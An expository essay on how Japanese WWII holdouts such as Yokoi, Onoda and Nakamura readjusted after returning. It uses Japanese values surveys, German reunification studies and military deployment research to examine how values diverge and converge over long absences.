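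Trefalt (2003) writes in *Japanese Army Stragglers and Memories of the War in Japan, 1950–1975* that these soldiers hid out of fear, shame and disbelief. They had little or no contact with the outside world, and almost everyone at home thought they were dead. The three best-known holdouts otherwise differed a great deal.

| | Yokoi | Onoda | Nakamura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left hiding | Guam, January 1972 | Lubang, March 1974 | Morotai, December 1974 |
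| Age | 56 | 51 | Early or mid-fifties |
| Company | Small groups, then two neighbours until 1964 | Three companions at first, the last until October 1972 | A group of soldiers, on and off, until some time in the 1950s |
| Time alone at the end | About 8 years | About 16 months | About 20 years |
| News from outside | Leaflets, newspapers, loudspeaker calls | Leaflets, newspapers, loudspeaker calls, radio, search parties | Unclear, though he had some contact with a local hunter |

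### Yokoi's second life

*Private Yokoi's War and Life on Guam, 1944–1972* (Hatashin, 2009) gives the fullest account of any of these returns. It combines a translation of Yokoi's memoir with his nephew's account of the years that followed. The army sent Yokoi, a tailor, to Guam a few months before the Americans invaded. When local men caught him near a stream in January 1972, he thought it was July, because the calendar he kept by the moon had drifted. He also thought they would kill him. In hospital he mistook an X-ray table for a beheading machine, and for several days he heard dead comrades asking why he was going home alone. He did not fully lose his fear of execution until April, when his hospital in Tokyo moved him to an ordinary room and left only one guard at the door.

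That fear makes his first public statements hard to interpret. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Japanese WWII Soldier Who Refused to Surrender for 27 Years*, he told the crowd that met him, "It is with much embarrassment that I return." He also apologised for not having served the emperor better. The historian Yoshikuni Igarashi, whose book *Homecomings* (2016) is about soldiers who returned late, thinks Yokoi was embarrassed because he realised he had suffered for no good reason. A reviewer of the book in the Asian Review of Books disagrees, arguing that Yokoi was a modest soldier who felt he had not earned such a welcome.

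Hatashin suggests a third explanation, that Yokoi assumed army intelligence officers were listening and was trying to justify being alive. He told the governor of Guam that he would preach peace between Japan and the United States, but a day later, in Tokyo, he said that his experience might be useful if Japan had to fight again. By June he could not remember what he had said. Because he may have been frightened when he made these statements, his later conduct is better evidence of his values.

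Yokoi met Mihoko, a 44-year-old woman from Kyoto, in August 1972, when she stood in for another woman at an arranged meeting. He first asked her whether she had come to gawp at him too. She told him off for his rudeness, and he replied that he liked people kind enough to scold him. They married on 3 November, after the health ministry had checked her medical record. Mihoko also considered herself a victim of the war, because it had ended a romance when she was 16 and she had not married before she met Yokoi.

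Members of the cabinet and parliament had reportedly pledged Yokoi 38.8 million yen, but Hatashin writes that only the prime minister's 100,000 yen arrived. His pension for the first year was 132,894 yen, or about $430. Private donors paid for most of his house. Many of them had lost relatives in the war and saw him as representing those relatives. Few people who leave prison after as many years as he spent in hiding receive similar support.

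He had planned to work as a tailor again, but the 1973 oil crisis made that seem too risky. In January that year he had told an American journalist that Japan's prosperity would be like a tower on shifting sand if the petrol stopped. Mihoko had thought he was talking nonsense because he had missed the country's recovery. By the autumn, the crisis had brought him months of bookings for lectures and television programmes about wasteful living.

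In July 1974 he stood for the upper house of parliament. He campaigned against inflation and money in politics, and for self-sufficiency in food and respect for parents and teachers. He spent 136,480 yen (about $440) and won 262,547 votes, which put him 73rd among 112 candidates for 54 seats. The result suggests that his values were closer to those of other Japanese people than his clothes of tree fibre implied. Smithsonian magazine reports that older people tended to see him as an inspiring reminder of an earlier age, while younger people more often found his refusal to surrender pointless. Part of the gap was therefore between generations who had both stayed at home, and surveys of Japanese values since the 1950s measure that part better than his election result does.

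Yokoi lost most of his invitations because of the campaign, and Mihoko remembers the quiet years that followed as their happiest. He took up pottery and bought a kiln in 1979. In June 1980, a Tokyo department store sold every piece in his exhibition in one day. By most standards he had readjusted successfully within ten years of his return, with a marriage, a home and a craft that other people valued.

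According to Hatashin, Yokoi had never thought of suicide on Guam, but he did in the Tokyo hospital, where strangers wrote to him calling him a coward and urging him to cut his stomach open. He often screamed in his sleep, and a few days before his death in 1997 he still woke up afraid that the enemy was chasing him. According to Nishino's (2017) review of *Homecomings*, Igarashi argues that Yokoi made good use of his fame but that it soon kept him from talking openly about his trauma.

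On his way home in 1972, Yokoi said he never wanted to see Guam again, though he might have to go back to thank people. He went back more than ten times, starting with his honeymoon. Television companies arranged some of these trips, but Mihoko noticed that an invitation from Guam could revive him when he was too ill to accept one in Japan. He missed the freedom of mind he had felt on Guam, and thought the green Japan his comrades had dreamt of seeing again was gone. Hatashin shares many of these views about modern life and may give them more weight than Yokoi did.

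Looking back on his 28 years of holding out, Yokoi judged the army harshly. He wrote that the officers who had taught their men never to surrender had surrendered and gone home to comfortable lives, while those who "faithfully followed the education of the time were really stupid".

### Hearing the news and not believing it

Yokoi had plenty of chances to learn that the war was over. In late July 1945 his group found a piece of newspaper about the Potsdam Declaration, the Allies' terms for Japan's surrender, and dismissed it as propaganda. A few weeks later a voice over a loudspeaker announced in fluent Japanese that the war had ended, but the Americans had shelled the group that same morning. Earlier that summer, other soldiers had told Yokoi that a man who looked Japanese had appeared outside their hut just before somebody shot at them from behind.

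In 1946 a man calling himself Lance Corporal Yamamoto spent about a week calling on the soldiers to come out. An American flag was flying behind him, and he ended each announcement with a popular song, which made Yokoi suspicious because the army had banned such songs. Yokoi's doubts were reasonable given what he had seen. The Americans controlled the island, so even a true message had to come through them and would look like a trap.

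Yokoi was finally persuaded that Japan had lost by evidence that nobody had arranged for his benefit. By about 1963 he had noticed that Japanese aircraft no longer flew over Guam and that the American ones were a new, much faster type. Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* dates his realisation to 1952. On either date, he stayed in hiding for years afterwards because he still feared a court martial. The army's code of conduct forbade soldiers to live on and suffer the shame of capture, and conscripts believed that their families would suffer for it too.

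News affected people differently, as the history of Yokoi's group shows. In September 1945 it had seven members. Two of them, Nihei and Shimizu, were back in Japan by the end of 1946. Nihei had suggested surrendering the previous summer and knew some of the islanders. Bunzō Minagawa and another man left after a quarrel. Minagawa came home in 1960, but Yokoi never saw the other man again. Yokoi's last two companions, Shichi and Nakahata, died in 1964. The four men known to have returned did so over a span of 26 years, although all seven had hidden in the same jungle from the same patrols.

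Onoda received more information than Yokoi and resisted it longer. He was an intelligence officer, trained at an elite school for commandos, and his orders had prepared him for a long wait. Under them, he could not kill himself and had to go on leading as long as he had one soldier, even if he had to live on coconuts. He had been told that the army would come back for him, though it might take three years or five, so he did not take years of silence from headquarters as a sign that anything had gone wrong.

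In his memoir, Onoda wrote that he had gone to the Philippines taking literally a wartime slogan that all hundred million Japanese would die before the country surrendered. He reasoned that if people were still living in Japan, it could not have lost. When newspapers left by search parties described a busy, prosperous country, he and his last companion, Kinshichi Kozuka, therefore decided that the enemy had doctored them. They later got a transistor radio and reasoned similarly about the broadcasts, betting with each other on Japanese horse races they heard on it while rejecting whatever implied defeat.

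More news does little to weaken a theory like this, because its believers either fit each new item into it or dismiss the item as a forgery. Being together may have strengthened Onoda and Kozuka's belief, since each could confirm the other's reading of a leaflet and neither had anyone else to ask. Filipino police shot Kozuka dead in October 1972. Onoda was alone when Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old college dropout, came looking for him in February 1974.

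Large search parties had failed to bring Onoda out, but Suzuki, a young man alone with a campfire, did not look like a military trap. Onoda later wrote that he might have shot Suzuki if Suzuki had not been wearing thick woollen socks with his sandals, which no islander would do. Suzuki's polite Japanese convinced him that his visitor had grown up in Japan. Onoda still refused to leave when Suzuki told him the war was over. He came out in March, after his former commanding officer, Yoshimi Taniguchi, travelled to Lubang and persuaded him to surrender, as the website nippon.com recounts in *March 12, 1974*.

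Taniguchi's order succeeded partly because it was hard to fake. Onoda knew him, could see him and recognised his authority. Unlike the leaflets, the order also didn't require Onoda to conclude first that he had been wrong for decades. He only had to obey, as he had done since 1944, so he could stop fighting without deserting and come to terms with his mistake later.

Yokoi thought a similar visit might have worked on Guam, where loudspeaker announcements used the names of two senior staff officers. He wrote that he might have believed the announcements if those officers had come in person, and he thought many others would have come out even if he had not. Timing may also have helped persuade Onoda, who had been alone for over a year when the order came. Nobody can say whether Taniguchi would have persuaded him in 1954, when Onoda still had two armed companions.

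### Onoda and the people of Lubang

Over three decades, Onoda and his companions killed 30 islanders and wounded 100, according to Mike Dash History. They also shot cows and set fire to harvested rice near the edge of the jungle. Nearly all of this happened after Japan had surrendered. Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippine president, pardoned Onoda.

Japanese stragglers killed people on Guam too, including a younger brother and a nephew of Jesus Duenas, one of the men who found Yokoi. Both died after the war had formally ended. Yokoi later wrote that he was grateful for how well Duenas had treated him. To the islanders, the holdouts were an armed danger, and whether they adjusted well to life in Japan was a minor question. Most accounts focus instead on the men's loneliness and ingenuity.

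The Japanese press turned Onoda into a celebrity. In the Association for Asian Studies' *#AsiaNow Speaks with Yoshikuni Igarashi*, Igarashi says the media created a "larger-than-life figure" out of Onoda's rescue. At the airport, politicians eager to hand him their business cards pushed his elderly parents aside. Yet many Japanese were uneasy about a man who stood for loyalty to the old regime. Most found him "only admirable in the most acutely uncomfortable way", according to Trefalt, quoted in Mike Dash History. He was at ease with reporters, and in time won over many doubters by presenting himself as a self-reliant man of simple habits.

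Not everyone came to admire Onoda. Kozuka's father confronted him and blamed him for his son's death. Shin Ikeda, who had ghostwritten Onoda's memoir, later published his own version, *Fantasy Hero*, where he wrote that he considered Onoda neither a hero nor a brave man.

In April 1975, about a year after his return, Onoda left for Brazil to raise cattle in a community of Japanese settlers. He married the following year. In 1984, after reading about violence among young people in Japan, he started a school there that taught children outdoor skills. Nishino describes the move to Brazil as a flight from publicity and contemporary Japan, and it is certainly a sign that Onoda did not feel at home in Japan in 1975. But the move was also practical, because a ranch offered hard outdoor work among people who spoke his language and were unlikely to treat him as a national symbol.

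The school suited Onoda in the same way, because his years in the jungle were a qualification for the job. Many of the successful American lifers similarly drew on their time in prison when they became counsellors. Onoda never had to become an ordinary office worker, so his return does not show that he could have. But he ran his own life, stayed married and had a respected role until old age.

Onoda's view of the years he spent holding out seems to have changed with time and audience. In his memoir, he wrote that he felt like a fool when Taniguchi finished reading the order, and asked himself what he had been doing all that time. In later interviews, he defended having carried out his orders. The two statements are compatible, because an officer can believe he did his duty and still regret that nobody cancelled his orders sooner.

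### Nakamura's changed homeland

Nakamura was Amis, one of Taiwan's indigenous peoples. He joined the Japanese army in 1943 or 1944, and accounts differ on whether he volunteered. His unit went to Morotai shortly before the Americans landed, then scattered into the interior with orders to fight as guerrillas. He lived with other soldiers until 1946 or 1947, rejoined them in 1950 and left again a few years later. He later hinted that he had feared the Japanese in the group were plotting to kill him.

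He cleared a garden in the mountains and grew bananas, taro and red peppers. People in the nearest village said he had befriended a hunter who brought him salt and sugar, and Hatashin reports that he could make himself understood to local people in his own Amis language. He was therefore less cut off than "alone for 20 years" suggests, though it is not known what he learned from them about the war.

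The Indonesian soldiers who came for Nakamura in December 1974 had memorized the Japanese national anthem and sang it as they walked out of the forest. He was thin and terrified and did not resist. The anthem may not have reassured him, because he had been afraid of Japanese soldiers too, and it took him several days to believe that the Indonesians would not execute him.

Nakamura asked to go to Japan, the country he had fought for. He had never been there, and he had no right to live there because Japan had given up Taiwan after the war. He went home to Taiwan instead, which had changed more completely than the Japan that Yokoi and Onoda returned to. Chinese Nationalists had replaced the Japanese-speaking officials who ran the island when he left, and they governed in Mandarin, which he had had little chance to learn. He had three names, one from each period of his life, and the government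 there knew him by the Chinese one, Li Guang-Hui.

Nakamura's wife had remarried after the authorities declared him dead, and his son had grown up with a stepfather. She eventually came back to him, according to both Mike Dash History and Hatashin. In the Mike Dash History account, the couple renewed their vows and moved to another town, which the writer calls a happy ending of a sort. Hatashin writes that the second husband persuaded her to return, but tells a sadder story, in which Nakamura gave his money to his son, who became the richest man among the local Amis, lost his friends and left for Taipei. Nakamura smoked, drank and chewed betel nut heavily, and died of lung cancer in June 1979, four and a half years after leaving the jungle.

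An embarrassed public, including private donors and politicians, gave him far more than the tiny sum he was due in back pay for his 30 years. Mike Dash History puts the back pay at 68,000 yen, or about $230, while Hatashin puts it at 380,000 yen. Campaigners who had taken up his case also pressed for a law, passed in 1987, under which Japan paid two million yen to each surviving Taiwanese veteran and to bereaved families.

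The Japanese media showed much less interest in Nakamura than in the other two, according to Nishino's summary of Igarashi. A Taiwanese man who had served the empire and had no right to live in Japan was an awkward reminder of colonial rule. He also lacked Onoda's ease with reporters. When one asked how he felt about wasting three decades on Morotai, Nakamura replied angrily that he had not wasted them, because he had been serving his country.

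### The men who came home without cameras

Trefalt reports that more than fifty holdouts returned from New Guinea, Indonesia, the Philippines and several Pacific islands between 1950 and 1960. In the early years, most Japanese wanted to put the war behind them. According to Igarashi, even the roughly 3.67 million ordinary soldiers who came home after the surrender faced public hostility for losing the war and for surviving it. Unlike the holdouts, prisoners of war whom the Soviet Union sent home late had known that the war was over.

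Reporters covering the group that left the island of Anatahan in 1951 concentrated on its only woman and the men said to have fought over her. In 1955 newspapers briefly hailed soldiers from New Guinea as "living spirits of the war dead". The next year nine men came back from Morotai, where some had known Nakamura. Some of those who settled in Japan later said they had to pay their own hospital bills and spent decades in low-paid road work. One remembered that "everyone was quite unfriendly".

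Trefalt argues that the reception changed because Japan had changed, not because the later men were different. By the early 1970s the country was rich, and about half its people had been born since the war. A soldier with a rusty rifle now shocked them and led them to argue about what Japan had lost in becoming prosperous. But a longer absence did not always bring more publicity. In January 1990 two Japanese civilians, Shigeyuki Hashimoto and Kiyoaki Tanaka, came home after more than 44 years with communist guerrillas in Malaysia, and only a handful of reporters and family friends met them. They had known all along that Japan had surrendered, and they had fought for a cause that few people at home admired.

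The less publicized returns matter because the three famous men are unrepresentative. They survived for almost 30 years and attracted enough attention that others recorded what happened next. Fame also affected their return. Because of it, Yokoi got a house, an audience and letters telling him to die, and no study of three people can separate the effects of fame from the effects of years in the jungle.

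Yokoi's marriage and pottery show that a person can build a new life after 28 years in hiding, eight of them alone, though his nightmares suggest that the fear can persist. We can't tell from so few cases how often either happens, or whether eight years alone did more harm than sixteen months. Onoda had the shortest time alone and probably the easiest return, but he was also an officer in excellent health with a gift for publicity, which may have helped.

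The men who came home in the 1950s and in 1960 would have been a better group to follow, because there were more of them and most returned to private life. Masashi Itō surrendered on Guam in 1960, a few days after his companion Minagawa was caught. Itō married within eight months, had a daughter and later worked as a watchman for a film company. He and Minagawa flew from Japan in 1972 to see Yokoi, who was frightened in the Guam hospital. Yokoi wrote that theirs were the first familiar faces he had seen since his discovery.

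## How far do values move apart, and do they converge again?

People can come home with exactly the views they took away and find that few others still hold them. The width of the value gap on the day of return depends on where the two sides started and how far each has moved since:

gap on return = gap at departure + returnee's change − home's change

Each term can be positive or negative. In a hypothetical case, a woman and her home town both rate respect for parents at 6 out of 10 when she goes to prison. If she still rates it at 6 on her release but the town has dropped to 3, the gap is 0 + 0 − (−3) = 3. If the town has stayed at 6 and she has risen to 9, the gap is 0 + 3 − 0 = 3. In both cases, a survey at her release would show her three points above her neighbours, and only earlier measurements could show whether she or the town had changed. If both had dropped to 3, there would be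 no gap.

After a short absence, most of the difference between returnees' values and those at home may have existed before the returnees left. People who volunteer for Antarctica already differ from the average person, and the priorities of twelve astronauts hardly changed in half a year. Over decades, values at home can change a great deal, and that change is the easiest part to measure. No survey recorded Yokoi's or Onoda's values in 1944, but researchers have asked random samples of Japanese adults many of the same questions since 1953.

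### How far Japan moved while the holdouts were away

Nishihira (2016) writes in *Public Opinion in Japan* that the survey began partly because some Japanese were tired of hearing from Americans, and from Japanese admirers of America, what the Japanese people wanted. It has run about every five years, with face-to-face interviews and mostly the same questions (Institute of Statistical Mathematics, *Surveys on the Japanese National Character*). The 1973 survey took place after Yokoi returned and before Onoda and Nakamura did.

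| Answer | 1953 | 1973 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would adopt a child to continue the family line | 74% | 36% | −38 |
| Young children should learn that money is the most important thing in life | 65% | 44% | −21 |
| If good political leaders appear, the people should leave matters to them | 43% | 23% | −20 |
| Prefers to resist evil and live a pure and just life | 29% | 11% | −18 |
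| Prefers a life that suits one's own taste, without thinking of money or fame | 21% | 39% | +18 |
| The Japanese are superior to Western peoples | 20% | 39% | +19 |
| Would rather have a demanding boss who helps with private matters | 85% | 81% | −4 |
| Would miss a crucial meeting to visit a dying benefactor | 54% | 51% | −3 |

Most of these figures come from *A Study of the Japanese National Character* (Nakamura, Yoshino and colleagues, 2017). The figures on political leaders and Western peoples come from the Institute of Statistical Mathematics' report of the same title for 1998, which notes that the 1953 question about leaders was worded slightly differently.

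For the question about adoption, people said whether they would adopt a child unrelated by blood to carry on the family if they had no children. Suppose 100 soldiers had left with the views of 1953 Japan and kept them. On their return in 1973, 74 of them would have been in favour, compared with 36 in every 100 people at home, a gap of 38 percentage points. This gap describes the group, since a single soldier either favours adoption or doesn't.

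The real soldiers left in about 1944, so the survey doesn't cover the first nine years of their absence. In those years Japan lost the war, was occupied and, in 1947, abolished the legal household system that had given the family line much of its importance. So the full shift on this question was probably larger than 38 points.

Adoption is an extreme example, though. Sakamoto (2005), in *日本人の国民性 50年の軌跡* (roughly, "Fifty years of the Japanese national character"), found that views on politics, family and the goals of life changed most between 1953 and 1973, while views on close relationships changed little. The older view lost less than ten points on ten of the questions he compared, and seven of those were about close relationships. A holdout would have found that many people had changed their minds about heirs and politicians, but most still felt as he did about a boss or a benefactor.

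A longer absence doesn't always produce a wider gap either, because opinion at home can shift and then reverse. In 1953, 23% of Japanese adults thought that people must conquer nature to be happy. The share rose to 34% by 1968, during the economic boom, and fell to 17% by 1973, when pollution had become a national issue. Soldiers who still held the views of 1953 would have been 11 points below the national figure if they had returned in 1968, but only 6 points above it if they had returned in 1973.

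Old survey questions also miss disagreements about new issues. Sakamoto noticed that answers to the questions written in 1953 changed little after the 1970s, except that more people gave answers such as "it depends". On adoption, that answer rose from 7% in 1953 to 17% in 1973. He concluded that people's thinking no longer fit the framework of those who wrote the questions. A returnee may likewise have no opinion on an issue that others have been arguing about for years.

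### Why age matters in the comparison

Comparing a man in his fifties with the whole country mixes the effects of his absence with ordinary differences between generations. About half of the adults surveyed in 1973 were under 20 or not yet born in 1953. A soldier who had spent the whole time in Tokyo would also have disagreed with many of them.

The Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *#4.10 Adopt a child* (2017) breaks down the 1973 answers by age and sex. Among men in their fifties, about the age of the three best-known holdouts, 48% said they would adopt to continue the family line, compared with 26% of men in their twenties. Of the 38 points between the imaginary soldiers and the country as a whole, 26 separate the soldiers from men of their own age (74 − 48), and 12 separate those men from the country as a whole (48 − 36).

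Even 26 points may be an overestimate. Men in their fifties in 1973 had been in their thirties in 1953, and younger adults were probably already less traditional than the average of 74%. Sakamoto reports that most of the opinions that declined had been more common among older people from the start. If, say, 68% of men in their thirties had favoured adoption in 1953, the gap with their own age group would be 20 points. The 48% is also uncertain by about 7 points either way, because it comes from only 204 men.

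Fathers and sons who had never left Japan differed by 22 points (48 − 26). On the question whose answers changed most in twenty years, the imaginary soldiers differed from men their own age about as much as those men differed from men in their twenties.

The comparison changes the result more for some questions than for others, depending on how opinion shifts. Nishihira compared the answers of everyone in each survey with those of people born in the same years, and identified four patterns. The table shows what each pattern would mean for a holdout whose views have not changed.

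| How opinion shifts | Nishihira's example | Gap with the whole country | Gap with his own age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | Wanting a boss who looks after his staff | Little or none | Little or none |
| As people grow older | Having a religious faith | Little or none | Some, because others have aged out of his views |
| As new generations replace old ones | Preferred way of life | Wide | Little or none |
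| Among people of all ages | Adopting to continue the family line | Wide | Narrower, but still there |

A soldier who wanted a pure and just life above all would have seemed old-fashioned in Japan in 1973, but perhaps not to other men in their fifties. Nishihira warns that the data can't confirm the four patterns precisely. The researchers had planned to interview the same people again after five years, but so many had moved house that they compared different people born in the same years instead.

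Comparing returnees with people their own age is the right way to find out how the absence affected their values. It is less useful for understanding their daily lives, because they also have to deal with younger employers, officials and in-laws. A man who leaves prison at 55 and takes an entry-level job may find that most of his colleagues are in their twenties. His values would differ from theirs even if he had never been away, but he would have had thirty years to get used to the difference.

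### Do adults change their minds?

If most adults keep the same views for life, people of the returnee's age will have changed little, and the gap with them will stay small. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested this on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed some people three times, two years apart. They compared the theory that people form lasting dispositions early in life, and their answers fluctuate around them, with the theory that people keep updating their views as they learn new things.

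The test looks at which earlier answer better predicts the third. Simplified, the equation reads:

third answer = a + b × [w × second answer + (1 − w) × first answer]

If opinions are settled, the first two answers predict the third equally well and w is about 0.5. If people change their minds and keep the new view, the second answer predicts the third better and w is closer to 1. Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour asked between 2006 and 2014, Kiley and Vaisey found a complex pattern that was somewhat more consistent with settled opinions. Lasting changes occurred, and were somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

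If everyone in the country moved by the same amount, the constant *a* would absorb the shift and w would still be 0.5, so the test would miss a change that matters for returnees. Four years is also a short time. If support for adoption among men who were in their thirties in 1953 really did fall from 74% to 48% by 1973, it fell by an average of 1.3 points a year, or about 5 points in four years.

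*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) addresses the second problem with six surveys that followed people for much longer. It argues for a combination of the two theories, in which early life leaves a lasting mark but people can still change later, for instance after a major transition. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* says the field has generally found low rates of lasting change in adulthood, though some people shift substantially. Coming home after decades away is a major transition, so a returnee may be more open to change than the typical adult in these surveys.

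The Japanese figures show that adults can change their views substantially. In 1953, 74% of respondents were in favour of adoption. By 1973 only 36% were, including about 45% of those over 40 and more than a quarter of younger people. Many older people must have changed their minds, because they made up about half of the 1973 sample. If 74% of them had still been in favour, the national figure would have been almost 38% even if no younger people had agreed.

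Opinions on closely related subjects can change in different ways. Between 1958 and 2003, the share of Japanese women who would choose to be reborn as women rose from 27% to 69%. Over the same period, more people came to believe that men and women have equal natural ability for thinking. Sakamoto attributes the first change mostly to women of every generation changing their answer, and the second mostly to new generations, whose views had formed by the age of 20. Both explanations rely on a method that tries to separate the effects of period, age and birth year, which no method can do without extra assumptions because a person's birth year is the survey year minus their age.

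A long-term prisoner's views will probably differ less from those of people the same age than from those of the country as a whole, except on subjects where people of all ages changed their minds, such as same-sex marriage in the United States. In the General Social Survey, roughly one in nine Americans supported it in 1988 and about two thirds did in 2018, a rise too large to explain easily by younger generations replacing older ones. Someone who spent those thirty years in prison could have followed the debate on television, but would have had fewer chances than most people to have a colleague or neighbour come out to them.

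### When home moves towards the returnee

Values can converge again even if the returnee doesn't change. Soon after the holdouts came back, Japanese opinion moved slightly towards their values. Between 1973 and 1978, the share of people who said they had a religious faith rose from 25% to 34%. The share who named respect for parents as one of the two most important values rose from 63% to 70%, so Yokoi's 1974 campaign for it was less out of date than it might have seemed. Sakamoto dates this turn towards tradition to around the first oil crisis, but cautions that people were not simply returning to their old way of thinking.

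Most traditional views regained support only temporarily. Their long decline was still among the main findings of the 2018 survey, according to the *2021 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* in KAKEN, a Japanese database of publicly funded research. A returnee who waits for the old values to come back may be encouraged for a few years and then disappointed.

The holdouts' own generation kept changing too. In 1973, about 51% of people aged 50 and over favoured adoption to continue the family line. In 1993, when the survivors were 70 and over, the Institute of Statistical Mathematics found that 35% did. The drop was partly because the oldest and most traditional had died. But even among those in their fifties in 1973, 45% had favoured adoption, so some people probably changed their minds between their fifties and seventies. The size of that change is uncertain because the 1993 figure comes from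 only 127 people.

Deaths also help to close gaps between generations. In 1973, people aged 70 and over were 27 points more in favour of adoption than the country as a whole. By 2013 the difference was 5 points (25% against 20%), and almost everyone in the older group of 1973 had died. Two populations can converge this way without anyone changing their mind, but a single returnee can't. As others of the same age die, a returnee whose views haven't changed has fewer people who share them.

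### East and West Germany

German reunification in 1990 brought together two populations that had lived under different political systems for more than forty years. *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used reunification to estimate how fast values converge after such a separation. A large German household survey had asked in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. The researchers compared people who had lived in East Germany before 1990 with those who had lived in the West, wherever they lived when surveyed. They adjusted for income and other circumstances, since poorer people have more to gain from a generous state.

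East Germans wanted the state to do more than West Germans did, and the gap was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism the longest. The gap shrank between 1997 and 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln projected that change forward and estimated that the gap would almost disappear in one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the convergence to older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest to people changing their views.

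A forecast from two surveys depends heavily on how the gap is assumed to shrink. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gap falls from 30 points to 25 in five years. If it keeps shrinking by one point a year, it will close in another 25 years. If it instead shrinks by a sixth every five years, about 10 points (25 × (5/6)⁵) will remain after those 25 years. The second pattern is at least as plausible if the people who are easiest to persuade change their minds first.

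*Good bye Lenin revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) found that East Germans still favored an active state more than West Germans did three decades after reunification. This is consistent with the original estimate, whose range extends to about 2042 if counted from the 2002 survey. But it rules out quick convergence, even though East and West Germans had shared a language, a government and a television market throughout that time.

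Two societies can also develop new differences after they come together. In Germany's federal election of February 2025, the far-right Alternative for Germany came first in all five eastern states, with 32% to 39% of the vote, compared with about 21% nationally. Votes are not a direct measure of values, and the party's eastern support also reflects grievances from the years since 1990, so this difference should not all be attributed to communism. Similarly, a former prisoner's disagreements with a neighbour may have causes other than prison.

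Earlier differences and selective migration may explain part of the gap between East and West Germans that looks like an effect of forty years apart. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, found that social and economic data from before the Second World War already showed differences along the later border. About a fifth of East Germany's population then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left differed systematically from those who stayed.

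### Do emigrants keep the values they left with?

Emigrants are the closest large comparison group for returnees whose values still reflect home as it was when they left. In *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, Luttmer and Singhal (2011) found that immigrants in Europe held views on whether governments should reduce income differences that resembled the average view in their country of birth. Their children's views were also linked to the average view in that country, even though the children had grown up in the new one.

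Keeping some old values doesn't prevent people from adopting new ones. Inglehart and Norris (2009), in *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures*, found that Muslim migrants' values lay roughly midway between those of their countries of origin and those of the Western countries where they lived. Some of the difference between migrants and people in their countries of origin may have existed before they moved, since people who dislike their own country's customs have an extra reason to leave.

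Neither study shows whether emigrants keep the values their home country had when they left. To test this, researchers would have to compare emigrants with the home population both at the time of departure and now. Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, studied Americans whose ancestors had come from the same country in different periods. They used these Americans' trust in other people to estimate how much people in that country had trusted one another when the ancestors left. But the method assumes that families pass on the attitudes of their time, so it can't independently test whether they do.

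There were about 16 million East Germans, and many emigrants live near others from the same country, so people in both groups can keep old values by sharing them. A lone returnee has fewer people who share their old values and many more who contradict them, which may speed up convergence. On the other hand, a population's values can converge through its younger members, while any change on the returnee's side has to come from the returnee.

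East and West Germans who moved across the old border after 1990 more closely resemble a lone returnee. Boelmann, Raute and Schönberg (2021), in *Wind of Change?*, looked at how soon mothers went back to work after having a child. East Germany had encouraged mothers to work full-time, while West Germany had favoured a male breadwinner. East German women who moved west went back to work earlier and for longer hours than their West German colleagues, even after many years there. West German women who moved east adapted almost completely to their new colleagues' behaviour. In western firms that took in many East Germans, West German mothers also began returning to work sooner.

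Both groups of movers were surrounded by people with different habits, but only one adapted. Being outnumbered is therefore not enough to make people give up a value. The East German mothers may have kept their habit because it brought them an income and a career. Part of the convergence came from their western colleagues, whose behaviour became more like theirs.

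## How long does readjustment take, and what shortens it?

Values can take decades to converge, as in Germany, but returnees regain some other things much sooner. To find out whether a longer absence slows readjustment, researchers need people who were away for different lengths of time and similar people who stayed behind. Armed forces, which send soldiers abroad for months at a time, have both. Since 1973, American military doctors have also followed men who came home from Vietnam after being held as prisoners of war, some for eight years or more.

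### Soldiers who were away for months

The first few months at home are often the hardest. *Military Wives' Transition and Coping* cites a survey in which three quarters of the respondents named the first three months after their husband's return as the most stressful. Most participants in *Perceptions of the impact of military life on relationships*, a 2025 study of British personnel, described more conflict with their partners after a separation. One participant's partner had built a new routine with the children and felt that somebody had invaded it.

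Leanne Knobloch of the University of Illinois and her colleagues surveyed 555 American military couples every month for eight months, starting a week after the return. *Relationship changes of military couples during reintegration* analyses 7,387 comments the couples wrote about changes in their relationship. Over time, they reported fewer positive changes and more neutral ones, while negative changes stayed about as frequent. The joy of reunion may have worn off, or the couples may have settled down and had less good news to report. According to the Illinois News Bureau, Knobloch concluded that managing one homecoming smoothly does not make the next one easier for families.

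Most military families recover from a deployment, and RAND's *Study Finds Most Military Families Are Resilient in Face of Deployment* (2016) reports that after the service member came home, families on average functioned as they had before. Husbands and wives became less satisfied with their marriages over the same period, but RAND's *The Resilience of Military Families* notes that couples who had no deployment did too, so the absence probably wasn't the cause.

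A minority can get worse even when the average improves. Knobloch and Whisman's *A prospective study of marital distress and mental health symptoms* used surveys of soldiers from one month before deployment and from three and nine months after it. Soldiers with more marital distress at three months had more severe psychological symptoms at nine months, and those with more symptoms at three months had more marital distress later. Each problem may worsen the other, so time alone may not help a couple who are in trouble at three months.

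Divorce records suggest that the length of the absence matters. RAND's *Lengthy Military Deployments Increase Divorce Risk for U.S. Enlisted Service Members* (2013) summarises a study of 462,444 people who married while serving between 1999 and 2008. The more months they spent deployed in total, the higher their risk of divorce. Although 97% of the divorces came after a return, few people can arrange a divorce from a war zone, and a marriage may have failed months before it legally ended.

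Danger also played a part, as deployments to war zones raised the risk of divorce more than other deployments did. Among couples who had married before the attacks of 11 September 2001, those with a 12-month deployment to Iraq or Afghanistan were 28% more likely to divorce within three years of marriage than those with a similar deployment before those wars. Couples in both groups had spent time apart, so separation alone can't explain the difference.

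Some marriages suffer even without a separation. For *Coming Home Is the Hardest Part*, Luethke, Thompson and Folk (2025) interviewed ten American service members and veterans. One of them, under the pseudonym David, was deployed within the United States and lived with his family throughout. His account of readjusting resembled the others', and his marriage ended in divorce.

### Prisoners of war who were away for years

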